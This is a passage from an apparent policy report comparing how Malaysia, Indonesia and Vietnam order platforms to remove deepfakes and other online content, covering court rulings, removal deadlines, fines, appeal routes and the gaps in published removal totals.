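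On 6 February 2026 five Federal Court judges restored the words "offensive" and "annoy" to section 233. They said the section's purpose is to provide a safe online environment and protect people from harm, according to The Star's *Federal Court restores ‘offensive’ and ‘annoy’ in CMA, says not unconstitutional* (2026). The Court of Appeal had asked whether Parliament had a permitted reason to restrict offensive speech. The Federal Court instead held that a message whose dominant purpose is to cause harm or distress has no constitutional protection, so punishing it under section 233 does not restrict free speech.

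The same reasoning made the offence much narrower. Prosecutors must now show that the sender's dominant purpose was to cause real emotional distress or psychological harm. They cannot infer this intent from the content alone. Someone who posts for a legitimate purpose, such as political debate, satire or education, commits no offence, however offensive others find the post. The court also told the Attorney General to publish guidelines on when to bring charges. These had not appeared when LHAG wrote its analysis.

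The judges called the charge against Quah "baseless", four and a half years after prosecutors had brought it. Her lawyer, Malik Imtiaz Sarwar, said the court had "narrowed down" the scope of the two words, according to The Star's *Two words reinstated in Act* (2026). Bernama's *Govt Respects Federal Court’s Ruling On 'Offensive' And 'Annoy' Provisions* (2026) reported that the government also welcomed the decision. The words survived, but Quah's post could never have been an offence. Some of the court's examples of grossly offensive messages are still broad, including messages that target racial or religious sensitivities or attack the institution of the monarchy.

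The requirement of intent matters most for removals. The Federal Court has held that content alone does not prove the offence, so a request that cites section 233 covers only half of the offence unless the MCMC officer finds out who posted a reported clip and why. Platforms removed about 126 bullying-related items a day on MCMC's request in 2026, so officers are unlikely to have looked closely at the motive behind each. LHAG suggests that platforms use the court's test to assess posts that regulators flag. The test would give a platform a principled reason to refuse a request to remove satire, if the platform were willing to use it.

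### The licence for large platforms

Since 1 January 2025, social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in Malaysia have needed a licence from MCMC, but a platform could stay outside the system by not applying. A year later, the minister closed that gap by invoking a power to treat every service of that size as registered, according to the law firm briefing *Online safety in Malaysia* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026).

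The licence brings a platform under the duties of the Online Safety Act, but does not oblige it to grant every removal request. MCMC can now turn a user's complaint into a binding instruction and penalise a platform for weak safety measures in general, so a platform has to consider these powers even when MCMC sends a non-binding request. A code under the Act on protecting children also requires platforms to respond promptly to removal requests from MCMC and other enforcement agencies, though a reasoned refusal might count as a response. Because this duty is part of a child-protection code, it may not cover a request about a political clip that poses no danger to children.

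The licence's effect is hard to measure. Platforms were already subject to it when they removed 95% of the deepfake fraud posts in 2025. Without a comparable figure from before 2025, we cannot conclude from that rate that the licence made them more compliant.

The eight-million threshold could expose smaller services to broader blocking than large ones. In January 2026 Rahmat Lim & Partners expected a lower threshold to bring in platforms such as X, which suggests that X was below it. If harmful content is on an unlicensed service, MCMC instructs the companies that run the network, which must restrict "the relevant parts" of their service. Access providers can rarely block a single page, so a smaller platform could lose all its Malaysian users over a post that a large platform would delete. Malaysia has already blocked one whole service, the AI chatbot Grok.

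### From a user's report to removal

The Online Safety Act covers licensed platforms, licensed content services and network companies, including foreign companies that hold a Malaysian licence and provide their service there. It excludes private messaging features, which send content to "a specific and limited number of recipients" whom the user chooses. A public channel on a messaging app probably falls outside this exclusion, because anyone can join. MCMC's deputy managing director, Eneng Faridah Iskandar, said that the Act does not target "private conversations or individual opinions", according to Bernama's *ONSA Focuses on Harmful Content, Not Individual Users or Private Conversations* (2025). Only companies have duties under the Act, so they pay any fines. But the removed content belongs to users, who can still be prosecuted under section 233 for what they send.

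Child sexual abuse material and financial fraud have priority among the nine categories of harmful content. Regulations set deadlines for platforms to handle user reports.

| Step | Child sexual abuse material and financial fraud | Other harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Within 1 hour | Within 1 hour |
| Finish the initial assessment | Within 12 hours of acknowledging it | Within 12 hours of acknowledging it |
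| Hide the post from all users for 24 hours, unless the platform dismisses the report | Immediately | Within 4 hours |
| Make the removal permanent, if the platform confirms that the post is harmful | Within 1 hour of deciding | Within 12 hours of deciding |
| Restore the post, if the platform finds that it is not | Within 1 hour of deciding | Within 4 hours of deciding |
| Answer a user who questions the outcome, which the user may do within 15 days | Within 5 days | Within 7 days |

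Suppose a depositor reports the fake announcement about the bank at 8:30 pm. The platform has until 9:30 pm to acknowledge the report and until 9:30 am the next day to assess it. If it then treats the clip as something that may disturb public tranquillity, it has until 1:30 pm to hide it, ninety minutes after the bank was supposed to close. If the clip links to a fraudulent "safe" account, the platform has to hide it as soon as it finishes the assessment. A platform can act much faster than these deadlines require. The depositor can also report the clip to MCMC, which sets its own deadline in each instruction.

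The categories do not depend on whether content was made with AI, which produces a questionable order of priorities for deepfakes. A fake investment advertisement with a politician's face has priority because it is financial fraud, but an AI-made nude of an adult woman is classed only as obscene or indecent, so it can lawfully stay up for 17 hours after she reports it. Singapore gives platforms six hours to deal with explicit intimate images once a victim has served formal notice.

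The platform hides a post before deciding whether it is harmful. This is sensible for scams, since victims can lose their savings while a moderator deliberates. For political content, the 24 hours can matter more than the final decision. If a genuine recording of a candidate is reported as a fake on the eve of an election, the platform might restore it only after the polls have closed.

The Act is less strict than the regulations on two points. The text in the Laws of Malaysia series says a platform "may" hide content outside the two priority categories while it decides, and "may" restore a post that it hid as suspected child sexual abuse material or fraud and then cleared. Rahmat Lim & Partners describe both steps as obligations under the regulations, and Mayer Brown also lists the four-hour limit among platforms' deadlines. A platform could argue that the regulations cannot take away a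 choice that Parliament gave it, but few are likely to try, because missing a deadline can bring a fine of up to RM1 million. Directors and compliance officers can also be charged for a company's offence unless they prove that it happened without their knowledge, or without their consent and despite proper precautions.

These penalties encourage over-removal, because a platform that wrongly decides a post is harmful faces no specific penalty if it decides on time. The Act contains two safeguards against this. Measures to reduce users' exposure to harmful content must not "unreasonably or disproportionately limit a user's expression", and MCMC can order a platform to restore any content in the public interest. Both safeguards depend on MCMC. A poster can ask it to step in, but the Act gives the poster no right to have the content restored.

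The Federal Court's protection for satire does not extend to the Online Safety Act either. The joke about the minister and the lost bank key is not an offence under section 233 because the man who made it did not intend to cause distress. The Act has no test of intent and no exemption for parody, so a platform could remove a clip as harmful even if its maker could not be convicted for it.

The communications minister can expand or otherwise amend the list of categories, including the priority ones, without a new Act of Parliament, by an order in the official gazette on MCMC's recommendation. MCMC must first consult an Online Safety Committee, which includes representatives of five ministries, the police, the National Security Council, platforms and people with disabilities, as well as up to five experts. The Act reserves no seat for journalists or human rights groups.

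### What the two codes require for AI content

MCMC published two codes under the Act on 22 May 2026, and both took effect on 1 June. The Risk Mitigation Code's main rule on AI content requires platforms to prominently label generated or manipulated media, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC issues Risk Mitigation Code and Child Protection Code* (2026). In 2025 a member of parliament, Shamshulkahar Mohd Deli, asked whether the government would make publishers label AI content. The code instead puts the duty on platforms, which often have no record of how a user made a video and so have to rely on what users declare or on detection software. Either way, they will miss some fakes and may label some genuine recordings as AI-generated.

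The labelling duty applies even to harmless content, such as an animated birthday greeting. Platforms may still have to take down a labelled clip if it falls into one of the nine categories. They can use a different measure if it is more effective, which might let them replace visible labels once a better method exists.

The same code requires strict verification of users and advertisers, for example against government-issued records. This would make it easier to find the person behind a deepfake, such as the man with the bank clip, but also an anonymous critic. Section 233 still allows prosecutions over a post, and Quah's case shows how long a baseless charge can take to resolve.

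Platforms must also test their algorithms and assess their risks every year, including how people use their services during national crises. The Child Protection Code bars under-16s from opening accounts on social media services with eight million users or more, and requires those services to check ages against official documents. Both codes apply to platforms and do not specify what developers of video models must do. Breaching either code can bring a penalty of up to RM10 million. According to Marketing-Interactive, Fahmi has said that the rules allow penalties on platforms, but not on users, if deepfakes continue to spread.

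### What the removal totals leave out

On 30 June 2026 the government told Parliament that platforms had taken down more than 11,600 items of false or deepfake content since 2024. MCMC had received nearly 12,500 complaints about AI misuse in that time, according to The Star's *Teo* (2026). By 31 October the number of items removed had risen to 13,883, and 61 cases of AI misuse were under investigation, The Star reported on 17 November.

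If the two totals count the same things, removals rose from nearly 400 a month up to June to about 570 a month afterwards. They may not, because the June total covered "false or deepfake" content and the later one covered manipulated images and deepfakes. Dividing 11,600 by 12,500 gives 93%, but this may not be the share of complaints that succeeded, because a single complaint can concern several posts and several people can complain about one post.

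Deepfakes are a small part of what MCMC has removed. Its separate count of scam-related removals stood at 170,633 in October 2026, according to Astro Awani's *MCMC turunkan 170,633 kandungan dalam talian berkaitan penipuan*. That count probably overlaps with the deepfake count, since a fake video of a celebrity promoting an investment could appear in both.

The deepfake total does not separate fraud, sexual images, political content and harmless jokes, although the benefits and risks of removal differ greatly between them. The 13,883 items could be nearly all scams and fake nudes, which would be evidence of a regulator protecting victims, or they could include a few thousand parodies of ministers, which would be evidence of censorship. The ministry has given separate figures for some kinds, including the 439 requests about fraud in 2025 and 713 removed deepfakes of party leaders, but these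 cover different periods and leave most of the total unexplained.

The total also does not show who posted the items. A few organised scam networks may account for thousands of them, or thousands of ordinary users may have lost one post each. The 61 investigations do not show which happened, because one investigation can cover many posts and many posters may live abroad.

The totals do not show the legal ground for each removal, which is the most important omission for judging overreach. MCMC can base a request on section 233, other Malaysian law or a platform's own guidelines, and a court could test only the legal grounds. Because the totals count requests, they do not show how often MCMC has used its new power to issue binding instructions. They also omit how many requests platforms refused, how many posts they later restored, and how MCMC established that an item was fake.

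Before the Act took effect, a commentator quoted in The Star's *Online Safety Act 2025 welcomed but concerns remain over rights and privacy* (2025) called for transparent reporting on removals and clearer definitions of harmful content. The Act requires MCMC to keep a register of its directions on how companies must comply with the Act, but not of its instructions to remove content. Only licensed companies have a right to inspect the register, and they must pay a fee. MCMC could answer most of the open questions by publishing quarterly counts of removal requests by category, legal ground and platform, without naming any victim.

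### Who can appeal, and against what

In October 2026, the ministry told Parliament that appeals were a safeguard against unfair treatment by MCMC. It said anyone unhappy with an MCMC action or decision could go to the appeal tribunals under the 1998 Act and the Online Safety Act, and then to the High Court for judicial review.

The government adopted the rules for the Online Safety Appeal Tribunal on 29 December 2025, three days before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety (Online Safety Appeal Tribunal) Regulations 2025*. A High Court judge chairs the tribunal and sits with at least two other members. The tribunal can confirm or set aside an MCMC instruction, and the Act allows no further appeal, though judicial review is possible. The communications minister appoints all the members for up to three years and can remove one whose performance has been "unsatisfactory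 for a significant period of time". Having a serving judge as chair makes the tribunal more independent than a minister reviewing his own order, which is the first stage of review under POFMA, but the minister's power to remove members weakens that advantage.

The tribunal hears appeals against MCMC's instructions and directions, findings that content is harmless, and decisions on penalties. The tribunal's main limitation is that it does not hear appeals against a platform's own decision to remove a post, even one that followed the Act's procedure and deadlines. The poster can only question that decision with the platform, which has to answer but does not have to review it.

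Removal requests fall into the same gap. In September, Fahmi defended MCMC by saying that the platform makes the final decision. If so, a tribunal has no MCMC decision to set aside, and the safeguard his ministry described two weeks later doesn't cover the requests counted in the published totals. The government could resolve the contradiction by treating each request as a decision that can be appealed, but MCMC would then have to record a legal ground for every one.

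It is unclear whether anyone has used the appeal route against a removal request, and the ministry's reply did not cite a case. A poster would first have to find out that a request existed. The Act requires the platform to notify the poster when MCMC issues a binding instruction, but not when it makes an informal request. Someone whose video is removed "for breaching community guidelines" may therefore never learn that a government agency asked for its removal.

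The poster may have a better chance in the High Court than in the tribunal. The Online Safety Act allows judicial review of any "decision or other action" of MCMC, and a request could count as an action even if the platform made the final decision. The poster must first exhaust the other remedies under the Act, but there appear to be none for a request. The government would probably argue that a request has no legal force and that the poster's complaint is against the platform.

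## Indonesia: registration, automated orders and the four-hour deadline

Indonesia's digital ministry, Komdigi, relies less on platforms' voluntary cooperation than Malaysia's regulator does. It can order a platform to remove a post, fine it for each item it leaves up and eventually block the whole service. Since February 2025 it has sent these orders through an electronic compliance system called SAMAN. In March 2026 the minister gave platforms four hours to act on any order against disinformation or hate speech. Most of what Komdigi removes is gambling and pornography. Critics object to the much smaller share that concerns political speech. The ministry's published totals have no category for these removals.

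### From the statute to the decree

Indonesia's takedown rules start with the Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008, which Parliament amended in 2016 and 2024. The law prohibits indecent content, gambling, defamation, extortion, threats of violence, harmful false news and hatred based on ethnicity, religion, race or social group, according to *Bayang-Bayang Penyensoran*, a 2025 policy brief by Nidhal, Athalla and Alfarisi for the Center for Indonesian Policy Studies, a think tank. Article 40 gives the government a duty to protect the public interest. Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* reported that the minister, Meutya Hafid, cited Article 40 when she inspected Meta's Jakarta office in early March 2026, and said the duty covered misinformation and disinformation.

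Government Regulation 71/2019 implements the law and adds a much looser category, content that disturbs the public. Ministerial Regulation 5/2020 uses the same category and requires private online services to register with the ministry, keep prohibited content off their systems and block access to it on demand. Ministerial Decrees 172 and 522 of 2024 created SAMAN and its fines, and Decree 127 of 2026 set the four-hour limit for disinformation and hate speech.

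The phrase that matters most for political speech, "disturbing the public", comes from a government regulation, not the statute parliament passed, and the minister can decide by decree what falls under it. People posting online can find out fairly easily what counts as gambling, but it is much harder to predict what an official will find disturbing. The Center for Digital Society at Universitas Gadjah Mada found that government institutions define terms such as "terrorism" and "harmful content" differently from one another, according to Global Voices.

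### Registration as a means of pressure

The duty to register covers Indonesian and foreign companies, including cloud providers, social platforms and other apps with users in Indonesia. The definition is broad enough to include AI chatbots. A company that does not register risks a warning, a fine and finally a block by internet access providers.

The ministry enforces the registration requirement. In mid-2022 it temporarily blocked PayPal, Yahoo, the game store Steam and the games company Epic Games for missing the deadline. The legal aid organisation LBH Jakarta collected 213 complaints from workers affected by the blocks, and 47 of them had lost up to Rp1.5 billion (about US$97,000) because they could not use PayPal, according to Nidhal and colleagues. On 25 February 2026 the ministry cut off the login page of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. It promised to restore access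 once the foundation had registered, according to VOI's *Komdigi Promises Wikimedia Access Will Return to Normal After PSE Registration*.

The ministry has a reasonable argument for registration, because an order is of little use if nobody at the company receives it. But it could get a contact address without cutting off freelancers' pay. None of these blocks concerned a harmful post, so they are hard to justify as proportionate. They also make the ministry's threats over individual posts more credible, because platforms have seen that it is willing to block a large foreign service.

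### How an order moves through SAMAN

Before SAMAN, platforms seem to have ignored most demands. Between June and December 2021, the ministry asked Google to remove more than 500,000 web addresses, and Google removed 0.03% of them, according to Nidhal and colleagues. Some of those addresses may have been duplicates or already dead, but the removal rate is low enough to explain why the ministry wanted fines.

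An order begins with a report from a government agency or the police, a complaint from the public, or the ministry's own patrols. Komdigi checks the report and can send it back for clarification. Hutasoit (2026), in *Aturan Takedown Konten 4 Jam Lewat Kepmen, Komdigi Buka Suara*, quotes a senior official, Mediodecci Lustarini, who said the ministry gives the platform advance notice and time to respond before issuing an order. Nidhal and colleagues, writing a year earlier and relying on Decree 522, do not mention this notice. They describe the later stages, in which SAMAN notifies the platform automatically and the ministry sends up to three warning letters if the platform does not comply.

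| Stage | Urgent content | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Child sexual abuse material, terrorism and disturbance of public order; since March 2026 also disinformation and hate speech | Everything else, including gambling |
| Platform responds to the advance notice | Within 12 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Platform complies with the order | Within 4 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Ministry sends warning letters, up to three | Every 4 hours | Every 24 hours |
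| Fine | From the second letter | From the second letter |
| Block of the whole service | If the platform still refuses or does not pay | If the platform still refuses or does not pay |

Suppose the finance ministry reports the fake announcement about the bank at 10 pm and Komdigi sends the advance notice at once. The platform has until 10 am to respond. If Komdigi then issues an order, the platform has until 2 pm to comply, two hours after the bank was supposed to close. The platform could act sooner, and it is unclear whether Komdigi may skip the notice in an emergency. If Komdigi must always send the notice, the rule is much less severe than "four hours" suggests, but also less useful against a bank panic.

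Mediodecci explained that the advance notice lets platforms assess the alleged violation against their own community guidelines. If a platform removes the post at this point, it acts under its own rules, so the ministry has no reason to issue an order and the poster has no order to challenge. Malaysian removal requests leave posters with the same problem.

### How the fine works

Decree 522 sets the fine for each item by a formula, which Nidhal and colleagues reproduce:

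fine = content × users × business size × warnings × compliance record × virality × 5,000 points × Rp100,000

Each of the first six terms is an index. The content index, which depends on urgency, runs from 0.25 to 1, as do the indexes for business size and for the platform's compliance record in the previous year. The index for average daily users runs from 0.2 to 1. The index for warnings runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of letters. The virality index depends on how many people have viewed or downloaded the item. With every index at 1, the fine is 5,000 × Rp100,000, or Rp500 million (about US$29,000), which is the maximum that news reports usually cite.

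Because the indices multiply, most fines should be far below the maximum. For example, a very large platform that leaves up an urgent, widely viewed item might have a warnings index of 0.5 and an index of 1 for everything else except its compliance record. It would pay Rp62.5 million with the best possible compliance record, an index of 0.25, and Rp250 million with the worst. A platform that refuses many orders this year can therefore pay up to four times as much for the same item next year. This gives it a reason to comply even with orders it considers wrong, unless the ministry leaves successful objections out of the record.

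Even a fine of Rp500 million is small for Meta or Google, but it applies to each item, and Nidhal and colleagues warn that mass removal orders could produce fines of billions of rupiah. Such a fine matters more to a small Indonesian forum, although the indices for users and business size reduce it. For the largest companies, the main threat is probably the block at the end of the process.

Platforms are likely to remove too much. In *Komdigi's SAMAN system raises concerns over freedom of expression*, Shabrina (2025) reports that Nenden Sekar Arum, director of the digital rights group SAFEnet, warned that platforms would censor anything ambiguous to avoid the fine. The 2020 regulation adds to this pressure because a platform that complies only "may" be free of legal liability for what its users post. Nidhal and colleagues want the ministry to change this to "will". Singapore's POFMA gives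 platforms firmer protection.

A 2025 case shows that SAMAN can be much slower in practice than its 24-hour intervals between warning letters suggest. The ministry found pornography on X on 12 September. It sent its second warning letter, with a fine, on 20 September, and X removed the content two days later. VOI's *Komdigi Sends Third Warning Letter To X For Not Paying Administrative Fines* reports that the ministry sent a third letter on 8 October because X had neither paid nor replied. The case also shows that removing the content late does not cancel the fine.

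The national police's cybercrime directorate and several regional forces have bypassed SAMAN by sending demands directly to platforms, especially before public holidays and elections, according to Nidhal and colleagues. These demands may not appear in the ministry's records, so even complete SAMAN data could undercount removals.

### Who hears an objection

SAMAN introduced a way for platforms to object, which the 2020 regulation lacked. A platform can object after the second warning letter only if it has already removed the content and committed in writing to paying the fine. Otherwise it has to wait for the third letter, when the fine is higher. If the objection succeeds, the content can stay up or be restored.

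For pornography and gambling, the platform sends its objection to the minister. For other content, it sends the objection to the agency that reported the content and a copy to the minister. The minister then has ten working days to decide. In the bank example, the platform would have to send its objection to the finance ministry, whose minister appears in the fake. The ministry that issued the order makes the final decision, so the procedure fails the test of independence at both stages.

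Ten working days may be too long for a satirical clip about this week's news, which will have lost most of its audience by then, and too short for a complicated case of journalism or fair use, as Nidhal and colleagues point out. They recommend letting platforms object before they have to comply and having an independent panel decide. That would be too slow for a fake that could start a bank run. A better rule might let the ministry have a clip hidden for a day or two, after which it would be restored automatically unless a panel had confirmed the decision.

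People who post content have less recourse than platforms. According to Hutasoit, Mediodecci said that they can object to mistaken moderation. But the procedure in Decree 522 is for platforms, and private companies and civil society groups consulted by Nidhal and colleagues in 2025 complained that users had no independent review. The promise would be of little use unless the ministry specified where posters should file objections, how long an answer takes and whether the ministry must restore the post.

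### What counts as disinformation under Decree 127

Meutya signed Decree 127 on 13 March 2026. It applies to private platforms that carry users' posts, according to Seasia's *Indonesia sets 4-hour deadline for platforms to remove hate speech, disinformation*. Its two main provisions classify disinformation and hate speech as content that disturbs the public and public order, and require platforms to treat such content as urgent and remove it within four hours of receiving an order, according to Prayoga (2026) in *SAFENet Kritik Aturan Takedown 4 Jam Komdigi*.

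The 2020 regulation already set a four-hour limit for urgent content, and SAMAN applied it to disturbance of public order. The decree now treats all falsehoods as urgent, so officials no longer need to argue that a particular one is. A false claim about a village road has the same deadline as a fake announcement of a bank closure.

The ministry defines disinformation by criteria in "KM 128", apparently a companion decree. According to Hutasoit, Mediodecci listed several of them: the content does not match the facts, seeks to divide the nation, causes losses, could trigger social conflict or causes fear. It is unclear whether content must meet all these criteria or only some, which greatly affects how much content the definition covers.

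If one criterion is enough, an accurate report about toxic smoke could qualify because it frightens people, and so could the genuine recording of a banker admitting to losses. If content must meet all of them, even the fake announcement about the bank might not qualify, since it isn't meant to divide the nation. A sensible definition would require content to be both false and likely to cause one of the listed harms. Singapore's law for prosecuting people who post content has roughly this structure. Even then, the joke about the lost bank key could qualify if officials took it literally. Nidhal and colleagues found no clear guidance on satire or political criticism in the earlier rules.

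The decree's two main points do not mention AI. A deepfake becomes urgent only if the ministry considers it disinformation, hate speech or another kind of urgent content. An AI-made nude of an adult woman would normally count as pornography, which has to come down within 24 hours unless officials find another ground, while a false claim about a minister has to come down within four hours.

### The dispute in October and November 2026

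Public criticism of the decree peaked more than seven months after the minister signed it. Unggul Sagena, who heads SAFEnet's division on access to information, said platforms had also objected and had asked SAFEnet to discuss the rule with them. He argued that gambling and child abuse are fairly easy to recognise, but that telling disinformation from criticism, satire, opinion or journalism takes context and time. He expected platforms facing a four-hour deadline and the threat of a fine to remove posts before analysing them properly, according to Prayoga.

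His comparison is strongest for gambling, which has a 24-hour deadline although a moderator can often identify it in seconds. Child sexual abuse material was already on the four-hour track. The ministry could answer that a deadline should reflect how quickly harm spreads, not how easily the content is identified. A fake about ethnic violence can do its damage in an evening, while a gambling site does harm over months. But that argument supports a short deadline only for temporary measures, such as hiding the post or attaching a warning, and not a four-hour deadline for a final decision on whether a political claim is true.

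On 29 October the ministry replied that it did not intend the rule to silence the public, as Berlian (2026) reported in *Komdigi Tegaskan Aturan Takedown 4 Jam Bukan untuk Membungkam Masyarakat*. A few days later Mediodecci added that criticism and legitimate expression would not "automatically" become targets, and that the rule was not aimed at journalism. With that wording, a critical post could still become a target if an official finds that it meets the criteria. The assurance about journalism is a statement of intent, which a future minister could drop without changing the decree.

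Two cases from before the dispute also make the assurance harder to accept. In spring 2026, after government legal demands, platforms restricted a senior politician's video about the president and a post by the news outlet Magdalene about an acid attack on an activist, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia’s digital tightrope* (2026).

On 12 November SAFEnet and the media monitoring group Remotivi published a count of 127 restricted or removed posts up to 8 November, compared with 73 in their previous release two months earlier. They attributed 94 of the 127, or 74%, to requests from Komdigi, according to the anoni.net community's *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026). Because people reported these posts voluntarily, the count is evidence that critical posts are taken down but doesn't measure how often. People who fear reprisals may not report at all, and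 government critics may be more likely to report than people whose gambling advertisements were removed.

Mediodecci called the two groups' monitoring part of public control and offered to match their list with the ministry's records, according to Alfianto (2026), in *Ramai Pembatasan Konten Kritik, Komdigi Ajak SAFEnet dan Remotivi Cocokkan Data*. Because the orders go through an electronic system, the ministry can trace each one. It could publish the legal ground, date and platform for every order with little effort, without waiting for a complaint. Civil society groups demanded on 17 November that the ministry open its moderation data, as Prayoga (2026) reported in *Masyarakat Sipil Kritik Takedown Konten Kritis, Desak Komdigi Buka Data Moderasi*. Three days later the ministry said it was open to criticism and suggestions, according to Jawa Pos (2026), in *Kemkomdigi Mengaku Terbuka Terima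 Masukan soal Pemblokiran Konten*.

### What the ministry's totals count

Komdigi removed 4,198,606 items between 20 October 2024, when President Prabowo Subianto took office, and 15 April 2026, according to the news agency Antara. It published these categories:

| Category | Items removed |
|---|---|
| Online gambling | More than 3.29 million |
| Pornography | About 798,000 |
| Fraud | More than 41,000 |
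| Intellectual property violations | 9,217 |
| Not itemised (calculated) | Roughly 50,000 to 60,000 |

Gambling and pornography make up about 97% of the total. The published breakdown has no category for falsehoods, hate speech or deepfakes. Any posts the ministry removed as disinformation must be among the remaining 50,000 to 60,000 items, along with terrorism and everything else it did not itemise. There could be a few hundred disinformation posts or tens of thousands.

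The ministry sorts items by harm, so even the remainder is not an upper limit on the number of deepfakes. It would presumably count a fake video of a celebrity promoting an investment as fraud, and an AI-made nude as pornography. Without a separate marker for AI-generated content, nobody can calculate from these totals how many deepfakes Indonesia has removed. Malaysia's figure of 13,883 has many gaps, but it is at least a separate count of deepfakes and manipulated images.

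The total also combines very different measures. Most actions were against websites, while Meta's platforms accounted for nearly 199,000 items and file-sharing services for more than 181,000. Blocking a gambling site with thousands of pages seems to count as one removal, the same as hiding one Facebook post.

By 10 November 2026 the ministry had taken down more than four million gambling items. Mediodecci said it has patrols and a special team for gambling and pornography but relies mostly on complaints for other content (Santosa, 2026, *Komdigi Take Down 4 Juta Lebih Konten Judol*). Who complains therefore largely determines which alleged falsehoods the ministry examines. Ministries and police forces can also report content, and they have more staff to do it and more to gain from it than an ordinary user. The ministry could show whether this skews its decisions by publishing how many orders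 began with an agency's report and how many with a complaint from the public.

### Two courts, two parts of the chain

By August 2026, a civil society coalition that includes SAFEnet and Remotivi had asked the Supreme Court to review Government Regulation 71/2019. The coalition argues that the regulation threatens civil rights because it lets officials classify critical content as disturbing the public, according to EU SEE's *CSO coalition challenges content takedowns under Prabowo*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

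The choice of target makes sense, because a challenge to Decree 127 alone would have left the category of content that disturbs the public in place for the minister's next decree. The Supreme Court reviews regulations for conflict with statutes, while the Constitutional Court reviews statutes. If the Supreme Court struck out the category, the decree would lose much of its legal basis, because it places disinformation and hate speech in that category. The ministry could still order the removal of content that breaks a law, including harmful false news under the 2008 statute, but it would have to show a breach of a particular provision, which is harder than showing that a post caused unease.

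In September 2026 the Constitutional Court required the ministry to give notice before the government cuts off access to content. By mid-November the government was preparing a public notification system but had set no date for it, according to *印尼社群內容下架的監測統計與通訊部的回應* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of Indonesian reporting. SAFEnet wants the ministry to go further by giving the legal basis for each request and ensuring that affected users receive notice and can appeal effectively.

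Notifying posters would fix the most basic weakness in the procedure, since people cannot object to an order they do not know about. It would matter most when a platform removes a post under its own guidelines after an advance notice from the ministry. If the new system covers only formal orders, those posters will still not learn that the ministry was involved, and the ministry could avoid having to notify posters by relying more on advance notices. Because the system must work within the four-hour deadline, a poster may be notified only minutes before the post disappears, but could still object afterwards if the ministry sets up a procedure for doing so.

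## Vietnam: 24-hour removal, account controls and criminal penalties

Vietnam's police can act against a post and the person who posted it at the same time. Since 1 July 2026, the cybersecurity force of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has been able to require a platform to remove content within 24 hours, or within six if an emergency threatens national security. The demand needs no court approval. The force can also make the platform identify the poster within a day and suspend the account, and the poster may face a fine or prison. The government reports that platforms comply with more than 90% of demands.

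### From the 2018 law to the 2025 law

The 2018 Law on Cybersecurity gave companies 24 hours to delete prohibited content on the authorities' demand. Decree 53, the Government of Vietnam's *Quy định chi tiết một số điều của Luật An ninh mạng* (2022), added detailed rules on how the police make such demands and when foreign companies must store Vietnamese users' data in the country.

The current law, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật An ninh mạng* (2025), replaced the 2018 law and a 2015 law on network information security, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Cybersecurity Law to come into effect 1 July 2026* (2026). It keeps the 24-hour limit and adds the six-hour one. Decree 333 of 19 August 2026, the Government of Vietnam's *Quy định chi tiết một số điều và biện pháp thi hành* (2026), contains the rules for implementing the law. The government issued Decree 328, a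 separate decree on fake news and false information, on the same day.

The new law bans using AI to fake another person's video, image or voice "in breach of the law". That qualification means a fake is not illegal in itself, so a studio that recreates an actor's voice with his consent should be safe. The same clause prohibits using AI to create, post or spread any content that the law bans, whereas the general ban covers only posting and spreading. The man with the bank clip could therefore break the law by generating it, even if he never uploaded it. The clause is aimed at people who use AI, while a separate Law on Artificial Intelligence covers developers and labelling.

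### What the law prohibits

The law's lists of prohibited content overlap, but they fall into four broad groups. The AI-made examples here are invented.

| Group | What the law covers | AI-made example |
|---|---|---|
| Content against the state | Defaming the government; insulting the nation, its flag, leaders or heroes; inaccurate or incomplete maps of Vietnam | A weather graphic with an AI-drawn map that leaves out islands Vietnam claims |
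| Content against unity or policy | Dividing the people from the authorities; obstructing economic and social policy; harming the state's international prestige | A fabricated news report of villagers fighting the police over land |
| Content against organisations or people | Distorted or insulting claims; damaging calls for a boycott; faking a person's image or voice in a way that harms their reputation | The joke clip in which the minister closes the bank because nobody can find the key |
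| Harmful falsehoods | False information that causes panic, economic damage or difficulty for officials; invented claims about banking, finance or securities | The fake announcement that the bank will close |

Only the last group requires falsehood in every case. Unlike in Singapore, the joke about the key could be unlawful even if nobody believed it, because the test is whether it harms the minister's reputation. The map could be unlawful even if its creator didn't intend to make a political point. Image generators often get maps wrong, so people could easily break this rule by accident.

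Proving that a recording is genuine may not prevent its removal. The law also prohibits disclosing business secrets and secretly recording online conversations, and the police can demand removal on those grounds. For example, they could have a depositor's recording of a banker admitting to losses taken down because it discloses a real business secret.

*Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect* (Alam, 2026) reports that the ban on damaging calls for a boycott is one of the additions to the 2018 law. In March, a pro-Palestinian account announced that it would delete its boycott material before the law took effect. Other users began recommending "good companies" instead of naming bad ones. People thus removed lawful posts before the police could demand it, and government takedown totals will not include those posts.

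### Who decides

Under Decree 333, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity force decides which posts must be removed, sends the company a written demand and checks that it has complied. A military counterpart does the same for military information systems. An authorised official must approve each measure in writing, but the decree does not require that official to be outside the ministry.

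The force can demand removal on any of three grounds:

- The authorities have determined that the content threatens national security, opposes the state or incites disorder.
- There is a legal basis for finding that the content is insulting, slanderous or harmful to economic order, or that it is a falsehood causing panic or serious economic damage.
- The content falls under the law's list of prohibited acts, which includes the AI clause.

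For falsehoods, the decree adds that the damage must be serious enough to require removal, but it sets no such threshold for AI fakes. If someone writes a false rumour about a bank, the police should in principle consider how much harm it does, but if the same rumour appears in a faked video of the minister, they can rely on the AI clause without considering the harm.

The decree's procedure for removing a post does not provide for notifying or hearing the poster, or specify that the demand must give reasons. The procedure for shutting down a whole website or other information system has more safeguards. The Minister of Public Security must decide personally, the written request must state the reason and duration, and both sides receive a record. In an emergency, the ministry can request a shutdown informally, but if it sends no written decision within 24 hours, the system may continue to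 operate. Some of these safeguards, such as written reasons, would be easy to extend to individual posts.

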